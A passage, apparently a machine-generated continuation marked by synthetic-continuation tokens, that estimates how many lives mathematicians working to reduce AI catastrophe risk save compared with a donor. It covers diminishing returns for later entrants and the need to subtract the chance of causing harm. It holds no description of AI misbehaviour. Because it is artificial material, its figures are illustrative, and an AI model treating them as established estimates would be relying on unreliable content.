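With the 0.1-point cut, each mathematician falls right at Lewis's cautious threshold and saves 200 times as many lives as the donor. If the group is a hundred times less effective, each member still saves twice as many. If it is ten thousand times less effective, the donor saves far more. The group has to cut the risk by about 1 in 200,000 for each member to save as many lives as the donor. The table leaves out future people, and we can use it without deciding whether to ignore small probabilities. The hard part is finding out which row is closest to the truth.

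An equal share is also the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to join later, because the first people in a field usually take the most promising problems. If a second thousand mathematicians raised the total cut from 0.1 to 0.11 points, each newcomer would save 800 lives in expectation, not 8,000. That is still twenty times as many as the donor saves. But a third or fourth thousand might add almost nothing. Newcomers with rare skills, or with access to the people who write the rules, could add much more than the average.

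Each of them also has to subtract the chance of doing harm. A mathematician who has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe and one in two million of causing one saves 4,000 lives in expectation instead of 8,000. Both probabilities are far too small for him to observe in his own career, so he has to judge them by whether his work would mainly help people check AI systems or build stronger ones, and by who would use the results.
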